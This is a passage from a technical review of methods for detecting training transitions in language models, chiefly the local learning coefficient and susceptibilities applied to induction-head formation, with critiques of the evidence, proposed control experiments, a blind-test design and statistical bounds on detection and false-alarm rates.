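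A falling LLC followed by a bump in the loss is not specific to induction, because the pattern also appears in a small one-layer model, which cannot form the induction circuit. The comparison covers only early development and does not establish whether the one-layer model's LLC curve has boundaries between steps 6,500 and 17,000. A better control would be the same two-layer model trained on natural texts with few repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues found that training on such texts can prevent induction heads from forming. If the LLC curve still had boundaries at 8,500 and 17,000 steps without induction heads, those boundaries could not be evidence of induction.

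In both papers, it is hard to rule out that the method was tuned to detect a known event. The researchers knew that induction heads formed during training, worked with an architecture that others had already analysed, and had scores showing when the heads formed. Tuning is less of a concern for the refined LLC, because Wang and colleagues fixed the groupings on one run before applying them to three others. However, all the runs used the same small architecture and training settings.

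### What public checkpoints would allow

Neither paper tests the LLC on Pythia or another public series. The researchers trained all their own models, which let them save enough checkpoints to find plateaus. Pythia's early checkpoints are much sparser. LM3 ends at 1.3 times the step at which it starts, and LM4 ends at 2.6 times that step. If the same proportions held in Pythia, a stage like LM3 could fit between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, where induction probably begins. The two stages together would include only one or two checkpoints, too few to distinguish a plateau from a steady rise.

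Refined LLCs might still distinguish induction heads from other heads at the checkpoints on either side of the gap, but they could not give separate dates for two heads that formed within it. A fair test of the whole-model method would need a rerun of Pythia's first 1,000 steps with more closely spaced checkpoints. The smallest Pythia model has 14 million weights, about five times as many as the model in these papers. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so such a test should be feasible. Pythia models also have MLPs and more layers, and the existing results don't establish whether the LLC would show the transition as clearly in them.

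## Retraining experiments guided by susceptibilities

In the LLC studies, researchers observed models as they trained and compared the LLC estimates with what was already known about the induction circuit. A harder test is to use a method's output to choose a change in the training data, predict how the circuit will respond, and train new models to check the prediction. Researchers at Timaeus ran this test with the same two-layer model of 3 million weights, using a measure they call susceptibility.

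### How a head responds to a token

A susceptibility describes how one attention head would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. Let $\ell_{xy}(w)$ be the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and let $L(w)$ be the average loss. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in average loss when only the weights of head $C$ move away from the checkpoint. If a share $h$ of the data shifts to this one example, the average loss becomes $(1-h)L + h\,\ell_{xy}$. Weights sampled near the checkpoint, as for the LLC, then follow a slightly different distribution. Differentiating the average of $\phi_C$ under that distribution gives the susceptibility:

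$$\chi^C_{xy} = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

The covariance involves only the original distribution, so researchers can estimate the response without retraining. The refined LLC estimate for the head is $n\beta$ times the average of $\phi_C$, so the susceptibility is roughly proportional to how fast that estimate changes as the example becomes more common.

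Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for language models in *Structural Inference* and proposed a way to read its sign. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the average loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head normally helps to predict it. They call this expression, and they call a positive value suppression because the head seems to make the token less likely.

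A one-weight example shows that "suppression" can be too strong a word for a positive susceptibility. Suppose the average loss is $v^2$, the samples of the weight $v$ are normally distributed around zero with variance $s^2$, and the loss on one token rises as $c\,v^2$. The susceptibility is then $2s^4(1-c)$. It is negative if the token depends on the head more than the average token does ($c > 1$). It is positive if disturbing the head makes the token more likely ($c < 0$), but also if the head has no effect on the token ($c = 0$).

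The estimator gives another reason for caution. Baker and colleagues sample twice, once moving only the head's weights and once moving every weight in the model, and they take the average of $\ell_{xy} - L$ from the whole-model samples. Compared with a covariance computed from the head's samples alone, this adds the term

$$\mathbb{E}_C[\phi_C]\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{xy}-L] - \mathbb{E}_C[\ell_{xy}-L]\Big)$$

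which is positive for tokens that suffer unusually badly when the whole model is disturbed, almost regardless of which head is under study. This may be why Wang and Murfet report positive values for repeated sequences in every head, even though induction heads promote these sequences. Differences between heads are therefore more informative than the sign of a single value.

### The second component

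With enough tokens, the susceptibilities form a table with a row for each head and a column for each token in its context. After standardising each head's values, researchers can split the table $X$ into principal components:

$$X = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each component pairs a pattern over heads, $u_k$, with a pattern over tokens, $v_k$, and has strength $\sigma_k$. It thus links a group of heads to the tokens on which they respond differently from the other heads.

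Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including patents, emails and code, and analysed the two layers separately. The first component accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It is nearly uniform across heads and separates word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest it reflects the model having learned to divide text into words. The extra term in the estimator could also produce much of this component, since the term depends on the token in almost the same way for every head.

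The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the heads by function. Its token pattern has word endings at one end and what Baker and colleagues call induction patterns at the other. In an induction pattern, a pair of tokens occurs for a second time, and the second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. The two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads had positive values, and all the others had negative values. The chance of getting exactly these five by picking three of the eight first-layer heads and two of the eight second-layer heads at random is 1 in 1,568. The same kind of split appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues examined, each trained from a different seed.

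The calculation used no attention scores or list of heads, so this is better evidence that it identified the right heads than most methods provide. The researchers still had some freedom in interpreting the result, since they looked at three components and described them with six token patterns, including the induction pattern. The match also depends on counting the current-token head as part of the circuit, as *Embryology of a Language Model* does. A tester who expected only previous-token heads and induction heads would count that head as an error.

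The clean split also depends on analysing each layer separately. When *Embryology of a Language Model* puts all 16 heads into one table, the first-layer heads are mostly positive and the second-layer heads negative. The induction heads are then only the least negative heads in their layer.

Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibilities and either the loss on a token or the change in that loss when they ablated a head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information. It also means that ablation gives little direct support for interpreting susceptibilities in terms of expression and suppression.

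Larger models will probably need a different analysis. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal components alone to reveal interesting structure in them, because they respond to many more patterns. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues instead grouped 780,000 tokens by how the heads of the smallest Pythia model responded to them. They found 510 clusters, such as closing punctuation in mathematics and variable names in formulas. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for decomposing a model's activations, had found in a somewhat larger Pythia model. The clusters come from a finished model, so they don't show when any transition happened. Finding that out would be expensive because it requires analysing multiple checkpoints, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of each at about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

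### Following the component through training

*Embryology of a Language Model* applies the same measurements to checkpoints from the whole training run. The heads' average susceptibilities to induction patterns stayed small until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began rising rapidly sometime before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%.

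The timing of the second component's growth agrees well with the LLC stage in which the induction heads formed, from step 8,500 to step 17,000. But the researchers chose the checkpoints at steps 9,000 and 17,500 because they fall at the ends of stages that the LLC had already identified. The comparison therefore confirms that the component grew during the known transition, but it doesn't test whether someone could have dated the transition from susceptibilities alone.

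*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) examines the timing more closely, using a small transformer trained on the Pile with frequent checkpoints. It measures a related covariance, between the losses on two tokens. For tokens in the repeated parts of a sequence, this covariance jumped just after the induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise, so in that run it did not predict the onset.

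### The spacing fin

*Embryology of a Language Model* also looks for previously undescribed structure. It represents each token by its 16 susceptibilities and plots the tokens in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. Early in training, the points form a long, thin cloud. As the induction circuit develops, the cloud thickens because induction patterns move away from word endings.

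The other large change involved spaces, newlines and tabs. By step 9,000, a group of these tokens had separated from the cloud. It later rejoined the cloud as a projection that the researchers named the "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin come after other spacing tokens, and those farther out generally follow longer runs, some of them several hundred tokens long. The model therefore seems to respond differently to a space depending on how many spaces precede it, and may have some way of counting them.

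Finding the fin is closer to what developmental methods are for, because the researchers did not start from a known circuit. But they found it by eye, and they have not explained how the model would do the counting or which heads it would use. UMAP can distort distances, although the group at step 9,000 stayed separate when they changed UMAP's main setting. The fin may also be prominent because the tokenizer's small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

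Wang and Murfet tested the link between the data and the fin by editing the training text. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space, the fin lost its shape and its tokens spread towards one end of the cloud. They then tried to create a similar structure by replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of random length, up to 50. A new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. However, they plotted the retrained model on text containing the long runs and the original model on ordinary text, so some of the difference may come from the test text. Plotting the original model on the same runs of brackets would separate this effect from that of retraining.

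### Turning the second component into training weights

For the spacing experiments, Wang and Murfet chose the edits by hand. For the induction circuit, they derived them from the susceptibilities. If $dh$ lists small changes in the weight of each training token and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the heads' average values of $\phi_C$, then, up to a constant,

$$d\mu = X\,dh$$

To shift the heads along the pattern $u_2$, one has to find a $dh$ for which $X\,dh = u_2$. The token patterns are perpendicular to one another, so $X v_2 = \sigma_2 u_2$, and the smallest change that works is

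$$dh = \frac{v_2}{\sigma_2}$$

According to the theory, each token's weight should therefore change in proportion to its value in the second component. Induction patterns have negative values there, so giving them more weight should promote the circuit and giving them less should suppress it. Wang and Murfet tested this prediction.

1. They computed the susceptibilities of all 16 heads, in the original trained model, for about 4,000 steps' worth of training data.
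2. They projected each token's 16 values onto the second component, which gave the token a single score $s$.
3. They converted the score into a weight on that token's loss. Tokens with $s$ below −2 received a weight of $a$, and tokens with $s$ above 0 received a weight of 1. In between, the weight was $1 + (a-1)\,|s|/2$.
4. They trained four models at each of four settings, $a = 0$, 1, 2 and 4. Each model passed over the data several times, for up to about 20,000 steps.
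5. They measured prefix-matching and previous-token scores throughout.

A token with a score of −1, for example, received a weight of 0.5 when $a = 0$ and 2.5 when $a = 4$. These weights follow the theory only loosely, because the formula applies to very small changes and would also change the weight of word endings in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore tests the direction of the theory's predictions but not their size.

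| Weight $a$ | Induction heads | Variance along the second component (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. The share of variance in the last column fell sharply when induction heads were missing, but it did not increase with their number. It was lower at a weight of 4 than at a weight of 1. This share might indicate whether the circuit exists, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

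Setting the weight of repeated sequences to 0 nearly eliminated susceptibilities to induction patterns, but it also somewhat changed those for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the unweighted model had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. Increasing the weight produced more induction heads but a slightly worse language model.

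### What the intervention adds

In a single training run, the second component and the induction heads could grow together just because many things change at that time. The retrained models share an architecture, a set of texts and a training procedure, so the systematic differences between the four settings come from the token weights. Wang and Murfet also predicted the direction of each effect in advance and checked it with attention scores that were not used to choose the weights. Their result is therefore stronger evidence than another observation of the two growing at the same time.

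The result mainly supports the component's pattern over tokens. Retraining does not test whether its pattern over heads is correct, because a list of repeated sequences from any other source would have given similar weights. Wang and Murfet also did not train control models with the same weights assigned to randomly chosen tokens. Şahin and colleagues included such a control in their HAPAX experiment, and masking random tokens barely affected copying. It is therefore unlikely that the circuit failed to form at a weight of 0 merely because fewer tokens counted towards the loss.

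The models trained with a weight of 0 also provide a control that the LLC papers lack. They have the same two layers as the other models and were trained on the same texts, but they hardly form any induction heads. With the circuit nearly absent, their susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of the normal size. Wang and Murfet do not report LLC curves for these models. Such curves could show whether the stage boundaries near steps 8,500 and 17,000 disappear along with the induction heads.

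Retraining may have delayed the circuit's formation rather than prevented it. The transition ended at about step 17,000 in the original run, and retraining stopped at about step 20,000, which is too early to distinguish a long delay from prevention.

### Would removing repeated pairs do as well?

A simple rule probably suppresses induction heads about as well as susceptibilities do. HAPAX removed the abrupt transition by leaving the tokens that complete repeated pairs out of the loss. Finding repeated pairs takes very little computation, whereas Wang and Murfet estimate that computing the susceptibilities for their experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

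They argue that filtering can fail because one pattern may appear in many forms. HAPAX partly supports this, since copying fell further when Şahin and colleagues also excluded near-copies. An exact rule can also remove too much, because it treats a repeated "of the" like a repeated surname, although a model can predict "the" after "of" without induction. In a sample text from Wang and Murfet, the most strongly negative scores fall on rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards, where induction should help most. The second component may therefore pick out useful repetition more precisely than a lookup.

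Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. A fair test would train the same small model with three sets of token weights, equal in total: one from the second component, one from repeated uncommon pairs, and one assigned at random. If the first two gave the same result, the susceptibilities would have added nothing beyond a rule that researchers already knew. They could still be useful for a pattern that nobody knows how to describe, because the second component, unlike a lookup, doesn't require a description.

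### Earlier onset or faster growth?

Wang and Murfet found that heavier weights make induction heads form earlier, which seems to conflict with the repetition experiment by Aoyama and colleagues. In that experiment, more repetition made prefix-matching scores rise more steeply (a rank correlation of 0.93, $p = 0.002$) but did not significantly change the onset (−0.64, $p = 0.12$).

The conflict may be partly due to the small number of runs. The correlation was negative, so the onset tended to come earlier with more repetition. But the reported $p$-values correspond to only about seven runs, and with so few, even a fairly strong relationship can fail to reach significance. The result is therefore weak evidence that repetition has no effect on the onset.

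The two studies also use "earlier" in different senses. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, whereas Wang and Murfet compare whole curves and do not fit an onset. Suppose two models both begin to form induction heads at step 8,500, but the score rises from zero by 0.1 per thousand steps in the first and by 0.2 in the second. The first reaches a score of 0.5 at step 13,500 and the second at step 11,000, so the second curve looks earlier although the onset is the same.

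The size of the intervention differs too. Aoyama and colleagues counted any text with at least one repeated pair as repetitive, regardless of how many it had. No induction heads formed when the share of such texts was 30%, and the share cannot exceed 100%, so the range in which induction heads could form spans little more than a factor of three. Wang and Murfet changed the weight of each repeated token directly, by up to a factor of four.

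Under the toy model that Singh and colleagues used to explain the delay, both interventions should affect the onset. Multiplying the toy model's loss by four makes every quantity grow four times as fast and cuts the delay to a quarter. Reducing the share of useful texts should lengthen the delay in the same way. The effect may be weaker in real training, because common optimizers rescale their steps when gradients change size.

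Other differences make the experiments hard to compare. Aoyama and colleagues used a model with 50 million parameters, MLPs and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and trained it once on each text. Wang and Murfet used a much smaller model with no MLPs and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and trained it for several passes over the same data. All four of their settings used repeated passes, so the repetition can't explain the differences among them, but it could change how strongly the weights affect timing.

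*Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides independent evidence from Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. The researchers estimated the influence of each training sample, then retrained the models through the period in which a chosen head formed. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the rise in induction scores, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated gibberish.

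The researchers conclude that these samples mainly change how fast induction heads form, which fits the steeper slopes that Aoyama and colleagues found. Final scores were similar whether they removed or duplicated the samples, whereas Wang and Murfet's heaviest weights produced more and stronger heads. The difference may be because Wang and Murfet kept their weights for the whole run, while the Pythia experiments changed the data only during a limited window. The Pythia method also requires a head that researchers have already identified, while the second component does not.

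Applying the straight-line fits of Aoyama and colleagues to Wang and Murfet's 16 models would show whether the onset moved, provided the checkpoints were close enough together to distinguish an earlier start from a steeper rise.

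## Missed transitions and false alarms

Nearly all the tests on language models so far used runs in which researchers knew that induction heads had formed. To trust a method on a new run, a user needs to know how often it detects transitions that occur and how often it reports transitions that don't. None of the language-model studies measured both rates. The closest evidence comes from much smaller networks, which are practical to train many times.

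### A toy model with known solutions

The toy model of superposition is a small network that has to pass several numbers through a narrower layer and then restore them. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the LLC on a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions:

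$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Only one of the six numbers in $x$ is nonzero at a time. Each column of $W$ corresponds to one input and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and $b$ is a list of six offsets. Solutions in which the arrows form a regular polygon are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. A pentagon stores five of the inputs and a hexagon stores all six.

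The researchers derived the exact LLC for some polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its offset can vary without changing the loss. In the hexagon, all three are fixed, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC.

With these values, the free energy formula predicts when a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon:

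$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75$$

The last term comes from the prior. The solution is $n \approx 601$ samples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. But gradient descent never made this switch in their experiments, even with 1,000 training samples. So the theory can correctly predict a transition for a Bayesian learner even when ordinary training does not go through it.

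Gradient descent did go through other transitions. Chen and colleagues trained the network from 30 random seeds, starting near a four-sided solution to make transitions more likely. Seven runs had transitions, nine in total, and the estimated LLC jumped at every one.

This is a good result, but a user also needs to know how often the method gives false alarms. The other 23 runs could have served as controls, but the researchers do not show what the LLC did in them. They also set no threshold for what counts as a jump. The loss dropped at each transition too, so tracking only the loss might have worked equally well.

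Sampling was easier in the toy model than in a language model. With the standard choice of $\beta$, 1,000 samples give $n\beta \approx 145$, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ was only 1. Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$ for their two-layer language model, so the pull towards the checkpoint was far stronger. Even in the toy model, some estimates at the most degenerate solutions were negative. Chen and colleagues could correct these by adjusting the step size to the solution, but they kept it fixed along each run because they could not know in advance which solutions the run would visit.

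*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) adds a positive result from another kind of small network, one with quadratic units. Grokking is a delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to new ones. The paper derives exact LLC formulas for these networks and reports that changes in the LLC during training track the emergence of generalisation.

### The stress test

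In a 2026 forum post, a researcher described a harsher test of the LLC that also used a toy model of superposition with two hidden dimensions. The event to detect was a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of $W$, which measures how many directions the columns of $W$ use.

The researcher ran training 20 times with identical settings but different random seeds. Only about a quarter of the runs had a plateau followed by a clean jump, and about a fifth got stuck in a worse solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC at the steepest point of the jump was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

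That comparison may overstate how closely the LLC tracks the jump. The jump came late in training, so if the LLC tends to rise over a run, it would be higher at the jump than at most random points whether or not the two were related. It would be better to compare the LLC at the jump with the LLC at the same step in the experiment's 15 or so runs without a jump.

The post's most critical result is that the LLC drifted about three times as far over training when inputs were zero 30% of the time (a sparsity of 0.3) as when they were zero 70% of the time. The network can develop superposition at a sparsity of 0.7, but at 0.3 it keeps exactly two features, one per dimension, and has no transition. The researcher concluded that this falsifies the claim that LLC drift tracks circuit formation. The LLC signal also missed the emergence of individual features at around step 700 and corresponded instead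 to the late jump in rank.

The factor of three is hard to interpret because the two settings use different data. An input is present 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. Errors on it affect the average loss more than twice as often at 0.3, which makes the loss landscape steeper. This change of scale does not affect the true LLC, but it does affect a strongly localised estimate, so denser data could by itself produce some of the extra drift.

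The result also comes from a single forum post about a tiny network with no attention heads, and the post did not test the rule that Hoogland and colleagues use to mark stages. Their rule relies on plateaus in the LLC curve, so a curve that rises steadily would give no boundary, however far it rises.

The test does count against the looser practice of treating any large rise in the LLC as a sign that a circuit is forming. The language-model results also count against it. In the main run of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC rose by 26.4 while the model was learning which token tends to follow which, and by only 8.6 while induction heads formed, which is also a factor of about three.

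### False boundaries on a flat curve

The plateau rule has the opposite weakness of producing false alarms. Even when nothing in the model is changing and the true LLC is constant, the estimates scatter, so a smooth curve through them rises and falls slightly. The rule marks a boundary at every turning point of this curve because the slope there is zero. Heavier smoothing removes some of these turning points, but it can also remove a real one as small as the dip before the induction heads formed.

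The rule is therefore most likely to place false boundaries when the least is changing. This may explain why, in three of the five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained, it split the last stage, when the LLC hardly changed.

They reduced the scatter by giving the sampler the same random seed and the same batches of text at every checkpoint. Neighbouring checkpoints then have similar sampling errors, which makes the curve smoother. In a comparison on the linear-regression transformer, this method barely changed the curve's shape except late in training. But a smooth curve can make the estimates look more certain than they are. Repeating the whole curve with several seeds would show which boundaries stay in place.

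### A changepoint test on Pythia

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) tested a prediction about induction heads made before the data came in. The index takes its name from a theory of consciousness in which information suddenly becomes available to the whole brain once a stimulus is strong enough. Rahbar looked for similarly abrupt changes from one layer of a language model to the next.

1. At each layer, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some property of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, from the model's internal vectors.
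2. Plot the probe's accuracy $a$ against the layer number $d$ and fit an S-shaped curve:

$$a(d) = a_{\min} + \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{-b(d-d_0)}}$$

3. Record the steepness $b$ and average it over tasks and over different amounts of damage to the input.
4. Repeat this at 19 Pythia checkpoints, then apply PELT, an algorithm that splits a series into segments when the better fit outweighs a penalty for each split.

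Rahbar predicted that the steepness would jump when induction heads formed and keep rising afterwards. In Pythia-410M, PELT detected a changepoint at step 256, with an average steepness of 39.57 before it and 66.02 after it. PELT detected no changepoint in Pythia-1.4B, even though the steepness peaked at 291 and then fell to near zero by step 4,000.

Rahbar dates induction heads to about step 2,000 and therefore interprets the changepoint as a separate, much earlier transition. But Xu's measurements and the law of Aoyama and colleagues put the onset in Pythia between steps 256 and 512. The new segment begins at step 256, so the change happened between steps 128 and 256, one checkpoint interval too early. The changepoint therefore narrowly missed the onset of induction instead of preceding it by a factor of eight. The second half of the prediction clearly failed, because the steepness fell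 after step 1,000.

The changepoint may not be real at all. Ten of the checkpoints are at step 256 or later, and an average of 66.02 means that their values add up to about 660. The value at step 1,000 was close to 300, the cap that Rahbar set for fits that run off towards infinity, and Rahbar considers it a likely fitting artefact. Without it, the other nine values average

$$\frac{660 - 300}{9} = 40$$

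which is almost exactly the average before the changepoint.

The steepness values are also more precise than the measurements can support. According to Rahbar's formula, the probe's accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its range within $4.39/b$ layers, where $b$ is the steepness. That is 0.11 layers at a steepness of 40 and 0.07 at 66. Researchers can measure accuracy only at whole layers, so they cannot tell these curves apart.

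Even a sound changepoint would be weak evidence of induction, because the probes test other abilities. Five of the seven tasks concern grammar, including subject–verb agreement, which in Pythia-1B starts to improve around step 64. The study is still useful as a test of reliability because Rahbar stated the prediction in advance and reported where it failed.

### What a few seeds can show

A simple calculation shows how little a short run of successes establishes. As an illustration, suppose a method detects the transition with the same probability $p$ in every new run, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds in all of $n$ runs is $p^n$. At 95% confidence, $n$ successes rule out every value of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The lowest remaining value is

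$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | at least 47% |
| 5 of 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 30 of 30 | at least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |

A method that misses half of all transitions would still succeed in four runs out of four about 6% of the time. The five runs of Hoogland and colleagues support a detection rate of at least 55%. For the toy model, the sample size should be the seven runs with a transition, not the nine transitions, because two transitions in the same run are not independent. Success in all seven runs supports a detection rate of at least 65%.

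The same formula applies to false alarms. If a method correctly reports nothing in four control runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53%, and with no control runs there is no upper limit. These limits apply only to new seeds with the same architecture, data and settings, so thirty runs of one small model are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a twenty-layer model with MLPs.

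### Boundaries that match by chance

A second illustration concerns dates. In the main run of Hoogland and colleagues, the previous-token heads and induction heads developed mostly between steps 6,500 and 17,000. Suppose that someone placed four boundaries at random between steps 100 and 50,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each boundary would fall in that window with probability

$$q = \frac{\log(17{,}000/6{,}500)}{\log(50{,}000/100)} = \frac{0.961}{6.215} \approx 0.155$$

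and the chance that at least one of the four did so would be

$$1-(1-q)^4 \approx 0.49$$

A boundary would therefore fall somewhere in the window about half the time by chance, so finding one there is weak evidence that the method detected the transition. The exact chance depends on the range, and would be 38% if the range began at step 10 instead of step 100.

The published match is tighter than this because the boundaries do more than fall somewhere in a wide window. One is close to the step at which the prefix-matching scores started to rise, near 8,500, and another marks the end of the main rise, near 17,000. If each target covers the steps within 10% of these values, a random boundary hits a given target with probability $r \approx 0.032$. The chance that four random boundaries hit both targets is

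$$1 - 2(1-r)^4 + (1-2r)^4 \approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. With a tolerance of 20%, it is about 4%. These figures are somewhat too favourable, because the targets and tolerances come from looking at the result. A proper test would fix them in advance and date the rise from the attention scores alone.

Random placement is also a weak baseline. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which would be very unlikely if the boundaries were placed at random. But any other change that happens at about the same step in every run, such as the formation of the multigram circuit, would also produce repeatable boundaries. Only runs without induction heads could distinguish induction-head formation from these other causes.

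### The methods side by side

The table applies the five criteria to the main methods researchers have tried on language models. "Cannot" means that a method gives one result for the whole model, so it cannot identify individual heads.

| Method | Detects the event | Dates it | Names the heads | Stays silent without it | Works without tuning on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model LLC | yes, in 5 of 5 runs | encloses the rise of induction heads | cannot | untested | not established |
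| Refined LLC | yes | separates two heads, in one run | groups them, but other tests must label the groups | untested | partly |
| Susceptibilities | yes | untested without help from the LLC | yes, along with the current-token head | largely, in retrained models | partly |
| Participation ratio | yes, in heads already known | too early | no | untested | no |
| Training maps | no | no | cannot | untested | yes |
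| Ignition Index | doubtful changepoint in 1 of 2 models | one gap too early | cannot | untested | yes |

The training maps and the Ignition Index pass the last criterion but do badly on the first two. The methods that detect the transition best come from researchers who already knew when and where it happened. Those methods may simply be better, but the same pattern would appear if knowing the answer had helped the researchers choose their settings. A blind test could distinguish between the two explanations.

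### A blind test

The two-layer model from the LLC studies would suit such a test, because it takes little compute to train and researchers already understand its induction circuit. One team would train the models and another would run the detection method.

1. The operators write a program with every setting fixed, including the sampler, the smoothing, the tolerance for plateaus and the treatment of failed estimates. They also state what output will count as a report of the induction transition.
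2. The trainers produce 30 runs in which induction heads should form and 30 matched controls. Each control has the same architecture, batch size, text length and starting weights as its partner, but it trains on natural texts with few repeated pairs. Batch size and text length vary between pairs, so the date of the transition varies too.
3. The trainers measure prefix matching, copying and attention to the preceding token in every run, and record a window for the transition before they see any output from the method. They also confirm that the controls formed no induction heads. The limit that Aoyama and colleagues found for repetition comes from a larger model and may differ here.
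4. The trainers run the program on all 60 series. The operators never receive the checkpoints, because estimating the LLC requires training text, and the text would reveal which runs are controls.
5. The trainers also score some simple rivals: the date that the law predicts, the bump in the loss and the trace of the Hessian. A checkpoint series on which the sampler fails counts as a miss.

A boundary in a control run may mark some other change, so the useful comparison is between each control and its partner run. If boundaries fall in the recorded window as often in the controls as in the runs with induction heads, they are not evidence of induction. To measure false alarms caused by noise alone, the trainers could add a series of copies of a single checkpoint and run the sampler on each copy with new random numbers. The network doesn't change in such a series, so any boundary is a false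 alarm.

If the method detected the transition in all 30 runs, the test would support a detection rate of at least 90%. Detecting it in 27 runs would support a rate of at least about 76%. If the method reported no transitions in 30 control runs, the test would support a false-alarm rate of at most about 10%.

The compute required would be modest. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on specialised AI chips to train each additional model and about 2 hours to estimate its LLC curve with fewer sampling chains. At that rate, 60 runs would take about 210 hours. Their more precise LLC curve for the main model took about 200 hours on a single graphics processor.

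## What success on induction heads supports about other transitions

Researchers can already find induction heads without a new method. They want to use developmental methods to find changes that no one has described yet, including changes that could make a model dangerous. To trust a report of such a change, they have to argue that a method that works on induction heads also works on other transitions.

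### The argument and its premises

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. The method detected the induction transition because the model's structure changed.
2. The new transition resembles the induction transition in whatever made that one detectable.
3. The method seldom reports a transition when there is none.
4. A report of a new transition is therefore evidence that one occurred.

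The first premise can be false even if the method gives the right date, since it may have responded to the bump in the loss or to some other early change. The other two premises correspond to two rates. Let $d$ be the probability that the method reports a transition of the new kind when one occurs, and $f$ the probability that it reports one when none occurs. A report then multiplies the odds that the transition $T$ occurred by $d/f$:

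$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{no } T \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{no } T)} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a run contains the transition. Let $d$ be 55%, the lowest rate compatible with the whole-model LLC's five successes in five runs. A report of a transition then raises the chance to 55% if $f$ is 5%, but only to 11% if $f$ is 50%. Without control runs, the LLC's $f$ is unknown. The 55% figure also comes from induction heads in one small architecture, so applying it to another kind of transition already assumes the second premise.

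### What makes induction heads easy to detect

Induction heads form early in training, so it is practical to train many models past that point and save closely spaced checkpoints. The change is abrupt, involves only a few heads in small models, and is visible in the total loss. Induction heads also greatly improve predictions on the training data, and testing for them with the prefix-matching score takes little compute.

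Abruptness and a large effect on the loss make a transition easier to detect, at least with the LLC, because its estimator relies on the loss. A ready-made test only makes it easier to evaluate the detection method. The LLC could therefore miss a transition that barely affects the average loss, even if a good test for that transition existed.

Three other cases have fairly independent answers and lack some of these features.

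### Two solutions with the same loss

Wang and Murfet applied the LLC to a task in which one cannot tell from the training loss what a model has learned. Small transformers classify sequences of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. If an opening bracket is a step up and a closing bracket a step down, a correctly nested sequence ends at height zero and never goes below it. A model could instead use a simpler rule and check only that the sequence ends at zero, which means it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.

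The training data leave out every sequence on which the two rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules classify the training data perfectly. A model's score on the left-out sequences shows which rule it uses. The score is close to 1 if the model uses the nesting rule, which rejects them all, and close to 0 if it uses the counting rule, which accepts them.

At equal loss, the free energy argument predicts that a learner will prefer the solution with the lower LLC. Data that raise the LLC of one solution should therefore push training towards the other. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two types of sequence to which the two kinds of model responded differently:

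- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. More of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and their paths spend more steps below zero than above it. More of them should raise the LLC of the counting solution.

They added sequences of each type to the training data, measured the LLC of 15 existing models on the new datasets, and trained 100 new models on each.

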